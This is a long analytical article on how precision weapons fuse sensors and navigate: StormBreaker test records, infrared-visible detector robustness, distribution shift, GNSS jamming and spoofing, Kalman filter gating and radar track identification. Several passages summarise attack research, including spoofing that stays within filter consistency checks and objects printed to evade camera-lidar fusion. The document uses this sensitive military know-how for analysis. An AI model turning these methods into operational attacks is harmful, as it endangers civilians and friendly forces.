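The American StormBreaker, officially the Small Diameter Bomb II, is a 250-pound glide bomb with a much better public test record. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-53 StormBreaker (Small Diameter Bomb II)*, it improves on its predecessor by adding a radar, an infrared camera and a laser seeker in one nose, plus a data link that lets crews redirect the bomb after release. The bomb has three modes. In normal attack it uses its radar and infrared sensors, mainly against moving vehicles in bad weather. In laser attack it follows a laser spot, and in coordinate attack it flies to a fixed position.

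Early on, the bomb's new seeker modes had faults of their own. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) covers the bomb in an annual report to Congress. The 2017 entry, *SDB II*, records that two bombs in laser mode missed, and that investigators found the laser guidance algorithm inadequate against moving targets. In normal attack, the bomb did well against moving vehicles but had difficulty with stationary ones in some conditions. DOT&E gives no cause, though a weapon that relies on radar to pick vehicles out of the background would be expected to have this kind of difficulty.

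Before the formal operational test, the Air Force dropped 31 bombs in more realistic conditions, with satellite jamming, vehicles that stopped and started, and extra decoys to strain the bomb's recognition software. The 2018 edition of DOT&E's *SDB II* reports 25 successes and 6 failures. It also reports that the software, which classified targets as wheeled or tracked, engaged and classified them properly on 19 of 22 test flights. These categories are coarse, since they put a truck-mounted rocket launcher and a school bus in the same class.

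The operational test on the F-15E fighter ran from June 2018 to May 2019 and used 59 bombs. According to the 2019 edition of DOT&E's *SDB II*, 45 worked reliably, 9 failed and 5 did not count as valid tests, giving a reliability of 83 per cent. The test's scoring board had counted two more bombs as failures, which would lower the reliability to 80 per cent. DOT&E excluded them because a controller's system that was not yet in service had sent them faulty guidance data. The table gives the causes of the nine failures and the state of the repairs at the time.

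| Cause of failure | Bombs | Repair by late 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope in the navigation unit failed | 1 | Cause still under investigation |
| Protective cover struck the seeker's dome on ejection | 1 | New release sequence for the cover nearly finished |
| Electrical disturbance after the cover came off | 2 | Fix in the next software version |
| Faults in the encryption software | 2 | Fix in the next software version |
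| Seeker or its algorithms performed inadequately | 3 | Fix in the next software version |

Only three of the nine failures concern finding the target. Three others happened when the bomb threw off the cover that protects the seeker during carriage, and two came from the encryption software. Most of the failures therefore arose in parts that support the bomb's new abilities rather than in the sensing itself.

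The three sensors also depend on each other physically. They share a single pivoting mount, according to Microwaves & RF's *Successful Small Diameter Bomb II Tests Augur Production Phase*, and one cracked dome can disable the seeker. Early in the operational test, a cover apparently damaged the dome of a bomb in coordinate attack, a mode for striking a known position. The damage stopped the seeker and the sensor that sets the height of the explosion did not work, so an added component caused the mission to fail even though the attack did not need a picture of the target.

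Testers had also flown the seeker under aircraft for more than 483 hours, making over 2,260 runs at targets, and DOT&E reports no seeker failures during those flights. The problems with covers, electrical disturbances and encryption keys appeared when testers released complete bombs from the aircraft.

In 2018, corrupted data-link updates left one target outside the bomb's seeker's field of view, so its good sensors did not help. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II* reported in 2020 that ground controllers passed incorrect targeting data to the weapon because they used several radio kits that they did not know well. If such an error puts a different vehicle in view, a good seeker may guide the bomb to it. DOT&E's public entries list the number of successes and failures but not what the failed bombs hit, and its full assessment of the bomb on the F-15E is classified.

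Some repairs worked. In the operational test, every bomb in laser mode landed very close to the laser spot, and the software changes improved results against stationary targets. The Air Force approved the bomb for the F-15E in September 2020, and US fighters used it against Houthi sites in Yemen in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. The Navy declared it operational on the F/A-18E/F in early 2026 (Cosgrove, 2026, *Navy declares initial operational capability for SDB II on Super Hornet*).

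Even so, new problems have kept appearing. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that the Navy needed nine attempts to complete its last two tests, both against moving targets at sea, because of bad weather, wrong encryption keys, a stuck bomb and other problems. Only one of the two tests succeeded. A 2024 test also revealed a fault in the targeting software, and DOT&E expects to verify the correction during F-35 trials.

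### How a trained model combines images

StormBreaker's public record does not explain how its software merges radar and infrared data. Academic work on trained models shows how merging can go wrong, though most of it uses pairs of daylight and thermal images. Engineers can merge the two kinds of image at three points in the processing.

In early fusion, the software stacks the colour and thermal images before analysing them. Each pixel then has four numbers, three for colour and one for heat, and a single neural network learns from all four. The network can pick up combinations of faint signs, such as a slightly warm patch inside a slightly boxy outline. This method also requires the two images to line up almost pixel for pixel.

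In late fusion, each image has its own complete detector, and the software merges only the resulting boxes and scores. The "either" and "both" rules are simple forms of late fusion. Late fusion works well when a camera fails, because the other camera's detector doesn't depend on the failed one. However, it discards weak evidence. If each detector gives an object a score just below its threshold, neither reports the object, so the software has no detections to merge.

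Many current models merge midway. Separate branches first turn each image into a grid of features, which are numbers that respond to edges, corners or warm patches, and the network then blends the grids. In the simplest case the blend is

f = a·f_visible + (1 − a)·f_thermal

where the network learns the weight a from training images. Suppose it trains mostly at night and settles on a = 0.05. If the thermal camera then fails and delivers a blank image, the later layers receive 5 per cent of the visible signal and almost nothing else. They have never had to find a vehicle in such a weak signal, even if the picture from the daylight camera is excellent. More elaborate models compute a fresh weight for each image or region, which helps only if they have learned to notice that an input is bad. *EGM-Det* points out that most models learn to blend only from being told where the objects are, although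 the reliability of each sensor can change sharply with lighting, clutter and the size of the target.

### When one sensor dominates or drops out

Researchers have measured how much this matters by taking one sensor away. They usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects and reports fewer false ones. The version called mAP@50 counts the box a detector draws around an object as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50 per cent. Plain mAP averages the results over minimum overlaps from 50 to 95 per cent, so it gives lower numbers.

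Yang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection*, tested four detectors on public sets of paired infrared and visible images. They removed all the visible images in one test, all the infrared images in another, and various shares of each in the rest. The table gives the detectors' mAP scores on two of the sets when all the images of one type were removed. The LLVIP set consists mainly of pictures taken at night or in poor light.

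| Detector | LLVIP, infrared only | LLVIP, visible only | M³FD, infrared only | M³FD, visible only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFT | 60.4 | 21.8 | 12.6 | 34.5 |
| ICAFusion | 63.4 | 1.0 | 20.3 | 25.0 |
| DAMS-DETR | 69.3 | 15.0 | 26.9 | 46.6 |
| Scarf-DETR (new design) | 69.3 | 55.5 | 41.0 | 51.4 |

DAMS-DETR scores 69.6 on LLVIP with both visible and infrared images. Its score drops by 0.3 points without the visible images and by 54.6 without the infrared ones, so on these night images it relies almost entirely on infrared. A test with both cameras working would not reveal this, because the score would be high. On M³FD the model relies mainly on the visible camera, so an engineer cannot tell from the design alone which sensor a model depends on.

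A low score without infrared is partly unavoidable, because dark photographs contain less information. But Yang and colleagues avoided much of the loss by changing the network to accept one input or two, and by splitting some of the image pairs during training so that the model learned from each image separately. This raised the visible-only score on LLVIP from 15.0 to 55.5 without lowering the infrared-only score. The remaining gap of about 14 points is closer to the loss caused by not having the thermal camera at night.

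*Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) reports similar results from a newer test, which raised the share of incomplete image pairs step by step. On FLIR, a set of aligned images, the mAP@50 of one existing detector fell from 78.7 with complete pairs to 67.6 when a fifth were incomplete, 55.3 when half were, and 35.0 when all were. The paper's own model, FlexibleFusion, still scored 76.0 with every pair incomplete. Designers can now build detectors that lose little accuracy when a camera stops working. The makers of a given weapon may not have done so, but an army can check by covering one camera at a time.

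These benchmarks test the easy version of the problem, because they remove an image entirely and the software can detect that it is missing. A camera with ice on its lens still delivers a picture, and the model has to detect that the picture is poor. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), a study of drone detection, names motion blur in the visible camera and glare-like "bloom" in the thermal camera as typical cases. It tested two remedies, one that weights each camera by its estimated reliability and another that warps the two images into alignment and merges them. Detectors using the merged images always outperformed those using the visible camera alone, but they did not outperform those using the thermal camera alone.

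Adding a third sensor helps less than adding a second. *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection* (2026) combined visible and thermal cameras with an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness. Visible and thermal together reached an mAP of 83.42, thermal and event 74.86, and visible and event 66.32. All three did only modestly better than the best pair. The event camera helped mainly in particular situations where the other two failed. It may still justify its weight on a munition likely to face those situations, but the benefit will barely show in an average score.

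Misalignment can undo the advantage of a good pair of sensors. According to *LER-YOLO* (2026), most detectors that combine visible and infrared images assume that the two match or nearly match, and a shift of a few pixels can separate the two signals of a tiny target such as a distant drone. The model then receives the target's shape and heat in different places. A turning seeker can cause a larger shift. If it turns at 10 degrees per second and its two cameras, each with 640 pixels across a 10-degree view, take their pictures a thirtieth of a second apart, the images are about 21 pixels out of line. The two images of a tank that fills half the frame would still mostly overlap, but those of a truck 10 pixels long would not overlap at all. Misalignment therefore does the most damage at long range, where the weapon picks its target.

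### Attacks on fused perception

The benchmarks don't include deliberate attempts to mislead the detector. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers working on driverless cars tested whether fusion protects against such attempts, using systems that combined a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes printed objects designed to go undetected by open-source driving systems that fuse camera and lidar data. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time across several kinds of object, and every test drive in a simulator ended in a collision. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that feed false points to the lidar without altering the camera's input. Earlier attacks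 of this type failed against fusion, but a new version that kept the false points consistent with the camera's view significantly affected all eight perception algorithms in the study.

The particular models in both studies are now out of date, and defences have improved since, within limits. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021) protects against an attack on one sensor by training models to compare their inputs and suppress any input inconsistent with the others. It reported gains of roughly 20 to 48 per cent in object detection over earlier methods. *MMCert* (2024) covers attacks on two sensors and proves a minimum level of performance as long as the attacker changes no more than a set number of pixels in each image.

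Neither defence is much use against a good decoy. The heated plywood tank looks like a tank in both cameras' images, and it is a whole object rather than a few altered pixels in a picture of something else. StormBreaker's tests included decoys, and in September 2019 a team from Sandia National Laboratories examined ways of attacking its seeker. DOT&E said the team's report was due in 2020, but its next public entry on the bomb included no findings on the seeker.

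### High confidence on unfamiliar data

Recognition can fail just as badly with no enemy involved, when a model receives data unlike its training data, a problem called distribution shift. The best-known military case is an experimental US Air Force model that Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the model did well in perfect conditions, with input from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its own scores indicated 90 per cent accuracy. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, in remarks quoted by Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly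 Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021).

The mismatch follows from how many models compute a score. The network gives each category a number z, and a formula called softmax converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

score of category i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …)

With two categories, "missile" and "other", a score of 0.90 means only that the classifier's raw output for "missile" is about 2.2 higher than its raw output for "other". The score does not measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training set. Engineers can calibrate the scores on familiar data so that about nine in ten reports marked 0.9 are correct, but the calibration holds only for data of the same kind.

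For a weapon, the false confidence does more harm than the low accuracy. Suppose a munition attacks whenever the confidence score exceeds 0.8, and its designers expect one report in ten to be wrong. If the Air Force model had controlled it, 75 out of 100 attacks would have followed a misidentified target, and the threshold would have prevented few of them. Fusion can pass on the error if the software favours the more confident sensor. It would then choose a thermal model that reports 90 per cent confidence but is right 25 per cent of the time over a visible-light model that reports 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time.

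Simpson's account is one officer's summary of one trial, with no published sample size, and the model is five years old. Later figures are consistent with it. Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in imagery, identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Recognition models have improved a great deal since then, which narrows the gap on familiar scenes but does not guarantee a sensible score on a vehicle or viewing angle missing from their training.

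A second sensor can help here, because disagreement between the two sensors' models is a useful sign that a scene is unfamiliar. But armed forces often have plenty of one kind of data, such as satellite and drone pictures, and very little of any other, according to the article quoted on Slashdot. A newly added sensor will usually rely on a kind that is scarce, so its model may start with fewer examples, from fewer places and seasons, than the model it is supposed to check.

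### Does richer sensing spare civilians?

Brimstone's added seeker made the missile acceptable for use among civilians by bringing a person's choice of target into its guidance. FlightGlobal's account of the upgrade likewise credits the "man-in-the-loop" function with reducing targeting errors. Brimstone is the obvious example for supporters of better seekers, who often argue that a weapon that perceives more will harm fewer civilians. The case supports keeping a person with a good camera involved until impact, but it provides little evidence about missiles that recognise targets by themselves.

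StormBreaker also has safeguards that depend more on the data link and planning software than on its three sensors. In tests, crews called off an attack after release and set an exclusion zone, an area in which the bomb will not engage a target. Planning took over 50 minutes per bomb instead of the required 5. This was partly because the process for drawing exclusion zones was poor, so a crew in a hurry may leave the zone out.

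Even a perfect recognition model would identify only the type of object, while the lawfulness of an attack also depends on facts that may not be in the image. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank normally qualifies by its nature, but a bus qualifies only through its use, for example while it carries troops to the front. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are protected, even though their uniforms have not changed. If civilians are nearby, the commander also has to judge whether the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which a sensor cannot measure even if it can count the people present.

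A strike on a school in Iran illustrates the difference between choosing a target and recognising it. According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an opinion essay, critics blamed the strike on an AI system's use of data from before the school opened, about a decade before the strike. The building stood next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. People took part in the decision, but nobody checked recent satellite images. If that account is right, a better seeker would not have helped, because the building was the weapon's intended target. Newer images might have saved the school if someone had checked them before choosing the target.

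Recognising the type of an object can still protect civilians when the type strongly indicates who is using it. StormBreaker's distinction between wheeled and tracked vehicles is crude, but where the enemy has tanks and the villagers have cars, a bomb that attacks only tracked vehicles would spare most civilian traffic. It would not protect a villager using a tracked excavator to clear rubble after an earlier strike.

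## Navigation when satellite signals are jammed or faked

A bomb that attacks only tracked vehicles must still search the right area to spare a village's cars. Commanders set many of a weapon's limits in map coordinates, such as the area to search and the zones to avoid, and the weapon applies them using its own estimate of its position. If that estimate is 3 kilometres too far west, the weapon will search an area 3 kilometres too far east. The exclusion zone around a hospital will shift by the same distance and no longer cover the hospital.

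A munition that has the wrong position may hit a tank on its own side even if every other part works perfectly. Its cameras can deliver a sharp picture, its recognition model can correctly label the tank as a tank, and its guidance can steer accurately. The software's boundary check does not catch the mistake because it uses the same wrong position. An operator watching the video might notice that an expected river is missing, but only while the radio link works.

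### Satellites, inertial sensors and cameras

In satellite navigation systems such as GPS, satellites about 20,000 kilometres away send precise time signals, and a receiver calculates its location from how long signals from several of them take to arrive, as Naharnet's *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* explains. Radio waves travel 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so small timing errors matter. Errors do not build up during a flight, because each fix (a single position measurement) starts afresh. However, the signals are faint when they arrive and follow a predictable pattern, so an enemy can drown them out or imitate them.

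Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure rotation, and software adds these up to work out how far the weapon has moved from its last known position. The software also adds up any measurement error, so a constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after time t. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position is off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten.

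Visual navigation uses a camera pointed at the ground. In visual odometry, software tracks how far features such as bushes and road edges move between pictures. This gives speed and direction, but small errors still accumulate. Map matching, which the example munition uses, gives a new position with each match. A related method, terrain matching, compares heights measured by a radar altimeter with an elevation map.

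*GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Train García, de Frutos Carro and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for all four methods. Most of the research team work for the Spanish autopilot maker UAV Navigation, so these are a manufacturer's figures. The terrain-matching and map-matching results come from running recorded flights through a simulator.

| Method | Reported error | Conditions that cause trouble |
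|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors alone | About 4% of distance flown (1.4 km after 36 km) | Any long flight |
| Visual odometry | About 1% of distance flown (360 m after 36 km) | Poor light, successive pictures with nothing in common |
| Terrain matching | 239 m on average over 187 km | Flat ground, very rugged ground |
| Map matching | 31 m over 36 km | Sea, desert, a different season, a changed landscape |

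Open water has no fixed features for a camera to match, and snow covers the field edges and paths shown in the stored imagery. *Fusion of Optical Flow and Dead Reckoning Algorithms for UAV Navigation* likewise lists uniform or poorly textured ground as a weakness of measuring motion from pictures. Shelling can also flatten a village that appears in the stored imagery.

### The Kalman filter, step by step

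Most navigation software combines these sources with a Kalman filter, which repeats a short cycle many times during a flight. For a position along a single line, the steps are:

1. **Predict.** Inertial data move the last position forward to a predicted position x. Its variance P grows a little to allow for drift.
2. **Compare.** The satellite receiver reports a position z with variance R. The gap between the two is y = z − x, and its expected variance is S = P + R.
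3. **Reject.** If the gap is larger than a set multiple of √S, the software discards the measurement.
4. **Correct.** Otherwise the new position is x + Ky, where the gain K = P / (P + R). The variance falls to (1 − K)P.

Suppose the prediction and the measurement each have a standard deviation of 10 metres, so P and R are both 100. The expected gap then has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 metres. Filters commonly reject gaps of more than three standard deviations, so the limit, or gate, is about 42 metres. If the prediction is exactly right and a false fix arrives 40 metres away, the filter accepts it. The gain is 100 / 200 = 0.5, so the estimate moves 20 metres away from the true position. The filter also lowers its estimated error from 10 metres to about 7, as it would after an accurate measurement.

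A narrower gate would reject this fix. One common version of the test usually sets the threshold at about two standard deviations, or 28 metres here. But genuine measurements also vary, and this gate would discard 5 per cent of them, compared with 0.3 per cent for the wider one. A false fix 25 metres off would still pass and move the estimate by 12.5 metres.

The errors from repeated false fixes add up. If the prediction's standard deviation grows back to 10 metres between fixes, three fixes that each lie 40 metres beyond the current prediction shift the estimate by 60 metres. The army fitted visual navigation to protect against false satellite signals, but a correct camera match on the map would now lie 60 metres from the prediction. If that match has the same accuracy as a satellite fix, it falls outside the 42-metre gate and the filter rejects it.

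### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with strong radio noise, so the receiver cannot calculate its position. Spoofing transmits imitation signals that cause the receiver to calculate a false position. Jamming and spoofing can have opposite effects on how a weapon fails.

Under jamming, the filter has no satellite measurements to check its predictions against, so it keeps predicting and its estimated error grows. If the designers have set the drift allowance correctly, this estimate roughly matches the real error. A munition that drifts by 4 per cent of the distance it flies, and must abort once its estimated error reaches 500 metres, will abort after 12.5 kilometres without a fix. It fails to strike but avoids searching the wrong valley. Without the abort rule, it flies on and may come down far from its target.

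Under spoofing, the false fixes keep the stated error at 7 to 10 metres however far the munition strays, so the stated error never reaches the 500-metre limit. Spoofing can also cause navigation errors that continue after the false signal ends, because navigation software often uses satellite fixes to correct the small constant errors of the inertial sensors, and false fixes produce false corrections. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) warns that an aircraft's inertial system accumulates errors when it receives false position data.

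*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested sensor fusion against spoofing, using software from Baidu's self-driving cars that combined satellite, inertial and lidar data. Engineers had long expected fusion to defeat spoofing because the satellite receiver alone does not determine the estimated position. In 71 per cent of the study's worst-case calculations, fusion limited the shift in estimated position to less than 50 centimetres, too little to put a car off the road. In a few cases, however, the error grew exponentially until the software rejected data from the other sensors.

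The FusionRipper attack on a car's positioning software exploited periods when the software's uncertainty was relatively high. With the best settings, it produced enough error within two minutes that the car would have left the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts on each of six recorded drives. The study is six years old and assumed an attacker following close behind the car, and following a drone that closely would be harder. Even so, the result shows that a second source of position is not enough by itself to protect against faked signals.

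### Detecting a false position

Integrity monitoring means checking during the flight whether the position can still be trusted, and raising an alarm if it can't. The gate in the Kalman filter is a simple version. A better monitor also tracks the gaps over time, because ordinary errors point in all directions and mostly cancel out. In the worked example, the average of ten gaps should have a standard deviation of only 4.5 metres. With a three-sigma limit on that average, repeated gaps of 40 metres would trigger an alarm after four fixes, even though each gap passes the gate.

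Smaller gaps take longer to detect. If every false fix lies 10 metres from the prediction, the ten-gap average never exceeds its limit, and the estimate moves 5 metres per fix. An average over 100 gaps would detect this after 43 fixes, when the estimate has moved about 215 metres. The designer has to trade speed for sensitivity, because a test that can detect slow changes takes longer to react.

*GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, covers several detectors that compare satellite-derived positions with data from a phone's inertial sensors. Other detectors examine the radio signal itself. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* describes a method that checks for unnatural symmetry in signal strength. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so their signals should vary with the antenna's orientation in a way that is hard for a single transmitter on the ground to imitate.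 The method needs no special hardware and is intended for civil aviation.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) rates checks on signal strength and frequency as requiring few resources but ineffective against stealthy spoofing. It also covers cryptographic signatures, which let a receiver verify who sent a signal. These would stop a simple forgery, but an attacker could still record genuine signals and retransmit them with a delay, which is called meaconing.

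*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) reports the most pessimistic recent result. A neural network steered a simulated quadcopter around other aircraft, using positions from a Kalman filter. An optimisation program searched for the false satellite fixes that did the most harm while remaining statistically normal by the filter's measure. The attack cut the mission success rate from about 98 per cent to between 28 and 29 per cent, and raised the median collision rate from 2 per cent to between 70 and 72 per cent. On one measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, attack detectors scored almost 1 against a cruder attack but between 0.50 and 0.56 against this one.

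Panda's figures show that a filter's consistency test can pass while the mission fails. The test measures only the size of the gap between the filter's prediction and the sensor reading, but a small position error that is harmless over open fields can be fatal next to another aircraft. Panda searched for the worst cases in a simulator, so the figures do not predict how often a spoofer would succeed in the field.

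Train García and colleagues report a more encouraging result from a real flight. At Jammertest 2025, a trial with deliberate interference, a 10-kilogram drone faced five minutes of jamming followed by spoofing. The autopilot detected the false signals, stopped using satellite positions and completed its route with the help of its camera. This was a fairly easy case, because the false signals gave a fixed position and almost no speed while the drone was flying at tens of metres per second or slightly less. The camera also relied on pictures of ground the drone had flown over earlier, when satellite navigation was available. A munition flying to a target behind enemy lines will rarely have such pictures.

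### Drones that strayed over the Baltic

In spring 2026, Ukraine repeatedly attacked Russian oil ports near the borders of Finland and Estonia, and some of its drones came down in neighbouring countries. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace after being diverted* (2026) reports that one hit a power plant chimney at Auvere in Estonia in March, and another hit an empty oil tank at Rēzekne in Latvia in May. Nobody was hurt in either strike, but Latvia's defence minister and prime minister resigned after the second.

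Finland's investigation gives the clearest public account of why drones strayed. Police and border guards concluded that satellite navigation interference combined with wind had diverted the four drones found there, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (2026). Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) adds that all four carried a few kilograms of explosives and that one exploded when it hit trees.

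A drone that works out its position from airspeed and compass heading alone does not measure how far the wind carries it. A crosswind of 10 metres per second would push it 36 kilometres off course in an hour. Officials have not published how these drones navigated once they lost satellite signals.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, explained the Latvian strike differently, saying that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, called his statement the strongest public confirmation so far that Moscow uses this tactic. Steering a drone towards a chosen country would require spoofing, whereas jamming and wind are enough to explain the Finnish cases. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that Estonian prosecutors closed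 their investigation in October without establishing the drone's origin or exactly what had happened, because too little of it had survived.

The German political foundation KAS notes that only a small number of the hundreds of drones launched towards north-western Russia went astray. Drift explains this more easily than a reliable Russian method of diverting drones into NATO territory, although Russia could be using such a method sparingly. Either way, better target recognition would not necessarily have helped, because a model trained to find oil tanks would probably not reject one in Latvia.

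### Visual navigation in the war in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have turned to cameras for navigation. An association of Ukrainian arms producers attributes about 75 per cent of small tactical drone losses at the front to electronic warfare, according to Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian company Twist Robotics develops visual navigation system for drones*. The figure does not separate losses caused by lost navigation from those caused by lost radio links, and the association's members sell equipment to counter electronic warfare.

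Twist Robotics says that its map-matching module, OSCAR, is accurate to 20 metres, does not accumulate error, and works by day, at night and in fog. It also says that drones with the module have flown more than 500,000 kilometres, equal to 25,000 combat missions. Over the resulting average of 20 kilometres per mission, inertial sensors with a 4 per cent drift would be 800 metres off, so a 20-metre error would be a large improvement. But the company has not said how many of the drones reached their targets, so the distance flown does not show how often they succeeded. The claim about fog is doubtful for an ordinary camera unless the fog is thin enough for the ground to be visible.

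Other makers have published even less data. According to UNITED24 Media, Delian Alliance Industries reports testing its Osiris module over more than 3,000 kilometres in Ukraine and claims near-zero position error. UNN's *Ukrainian drones tested a western navigation system* notes that the company has not disclosed the test results. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Use Vermeer Optical Navigation System* reports that Vermeer had fitted its system to 40 to 50 drones. No independent measurements of drift or success under jamming appear to be public for any of these products.

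Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said in October that Russia's Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones now had optical navigation, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026). The drones navigate using stored pictures, which Murdoch (2026) describes as Google map imagery in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. Jamming satellite signals is much less effective against such a drone, but the drone now depends on its pictures. In December, UNN's *Нечутливі до РЕБ, але залежні від баз даних* (2026) reported an expert's view that mass use depends on Russia building up a database of terrain photographs.

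Camera guidance also changes the defender's countermeasures. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, reports a warning that Ukraine may have to switch off road and highway lights if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night. Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which varies slightly from place to place and can be measured in the dark.

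Visual navigation, which makers often advertise as immune to spoofing, is immune to radio spoofing if the module ignores satellite signals. But a wrong match on the map has much the same effect as a false satellite fix. OSCAR, for example, passes its coordinates to the autopilot in place of a GPS signal, so if the software matches the wrong village, the autopilot receives a precise but false position.

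The Kalman filter's gate is least useful against this error when the weapon most needs a fix. Suppose the example munition has flown 25 kilometres on inertial sensors, and its prediction has a standard deviation of 1,000 metres. The three-sigma gate then extends 3 kilometres on each side, so a match to a similar village 2 kilometres from the right one passes. If the matching software reports an accuracy of 10 metres, the gain is 0.9999, so the estimate moves almost the full 2 kilometres and the stated error drops to 10 metres. The filter would then reject a correct match a minute later, because it would fall far outside the new gate.

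Designers can reduce this risk by having the system accept a new position only after several matches in a row agree with each other and with the distance flown between them. If the system has mistaken one village for another, the road, wood and river that come next are unlikely to match the map too. This check takes time and works poorly over repetitive farmland. It works better when the distance comes from the inertial sensors than from visual odometry, which uses the same camera as the matching and so may share its errors.

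## Shared tracks and the identification of friendly aircraft

Air defence software decides which radar echo belongs to which aircraft by using a gate, the same kind of test a navigation filter uses to reject doubtful position fixes. The software then assigns each object an identity. Ships and missile batteries share the results by radio, so a crew may fire because of an identity assigned many kilometres away. Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft over Kuwait and Iraq in 2003, and a US Navy cruiser shot down another over the Red Sea in 2024. Each time, the crew thought it was firing at a missile.

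### From echoes to tracks

A surveillance radar might sweep the sky every four seconds. A jet flying at 250 metres per second moves a kilometre between sweeps, and the radar also receives echoes from birds, rain and hillsides. Tracking software predicts where the jet should be at the next sweep and looks for an echo within a region around that point, called a gate. If it finds one, it updates the jet's track, which records its estimated position, speed and heading. An echo that fits no existing track starts a tentative one, which the software might confirm after three echoes in five sweeps. The software deletes a track that receives no echoes for several sweeps.

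Even a single radar can lose an aircraft's identity this way. A jet that turns at five times the force of gravity is about 400 metres from its predicted position after four seconds. With a gate of 300 metres, the software misses the echo and starts a new track without a label. The old track, still labelled friendly, continues in a straight line until the software deletes it. A wider gate would include the jet's echo but also more stray echoes.

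Two aircraft can also share one track. A radar beam one degree wide covers about 1.7 kilometres at a range of 100 kilometres, so two jets flying 500 metres apart may return a single echo. When they separate, one keeps the track and its identity. The other appears in mid-air as a new, unlabelled object, as a missile might.

### Matching tracks from several radars

Each radar in a network builds its own tracks, and software must determine which of them describe the same aircraft. The software converts the tracks to the same time and map coordinates, then compares the distance between them with the expected error. If each radar's positions have a standard deviation of 100 metres along a given line, the navigation filter's three-sigma limit gives a threshold of 424 metres.

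This works only if the radars are aligned to the same north. Suppose radar B is misaligned by half a degree, which shifts everything it detects at 100 kilometres about 870 metres to one side. Two aircraft fly side by side at that range, one kilometre apart. Radar A places them correctly, at 0 and 1,000 metres along a line, and radar B places them at 870 and 1,870 metres. Only A's track of the second aircraft and B's track of the first are within 424 metres of each other, so the software merges those two and the screen shows three aircraft instead of two.

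The merged track can also carry the wrong identity. Military aircraft show that they are friendly through identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question and answer. If the first aircraft is a friendly jet and radar B has received its reply, the software attaches that reply to the second aircraft, which might be an enemy drone. Radar A's track of the jet has no reply.

Clock errors have a similar effect. Engineers can correct a steady misalignment by comparing many tracks of the same aircraft and removing the average offset. Widening the limit would join more duplicates but would also merge the tracks of separate aircraft. A network that matches tracks correctly can still count one report twice, as the two drones did in the earlier example.

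### From a track to an identity

Speed, height and path narrow down what an object can be. A jet that returns along an agreed route at the agreed height is probably friendly. An object that dives fast towards a radar may be an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the radar's signal. But a jet descending to an airfield near the radar can look much the same for a while.

IFF is a more direct test. An interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in an aircraft sends a signal, and a transponder in the aircraft being identified replies. Coalition aircraft in Iraq in 2003 used several modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy can hardly produce one. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have lost power, either side may lack the right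 codes, or the software may have attached the reply to another track.

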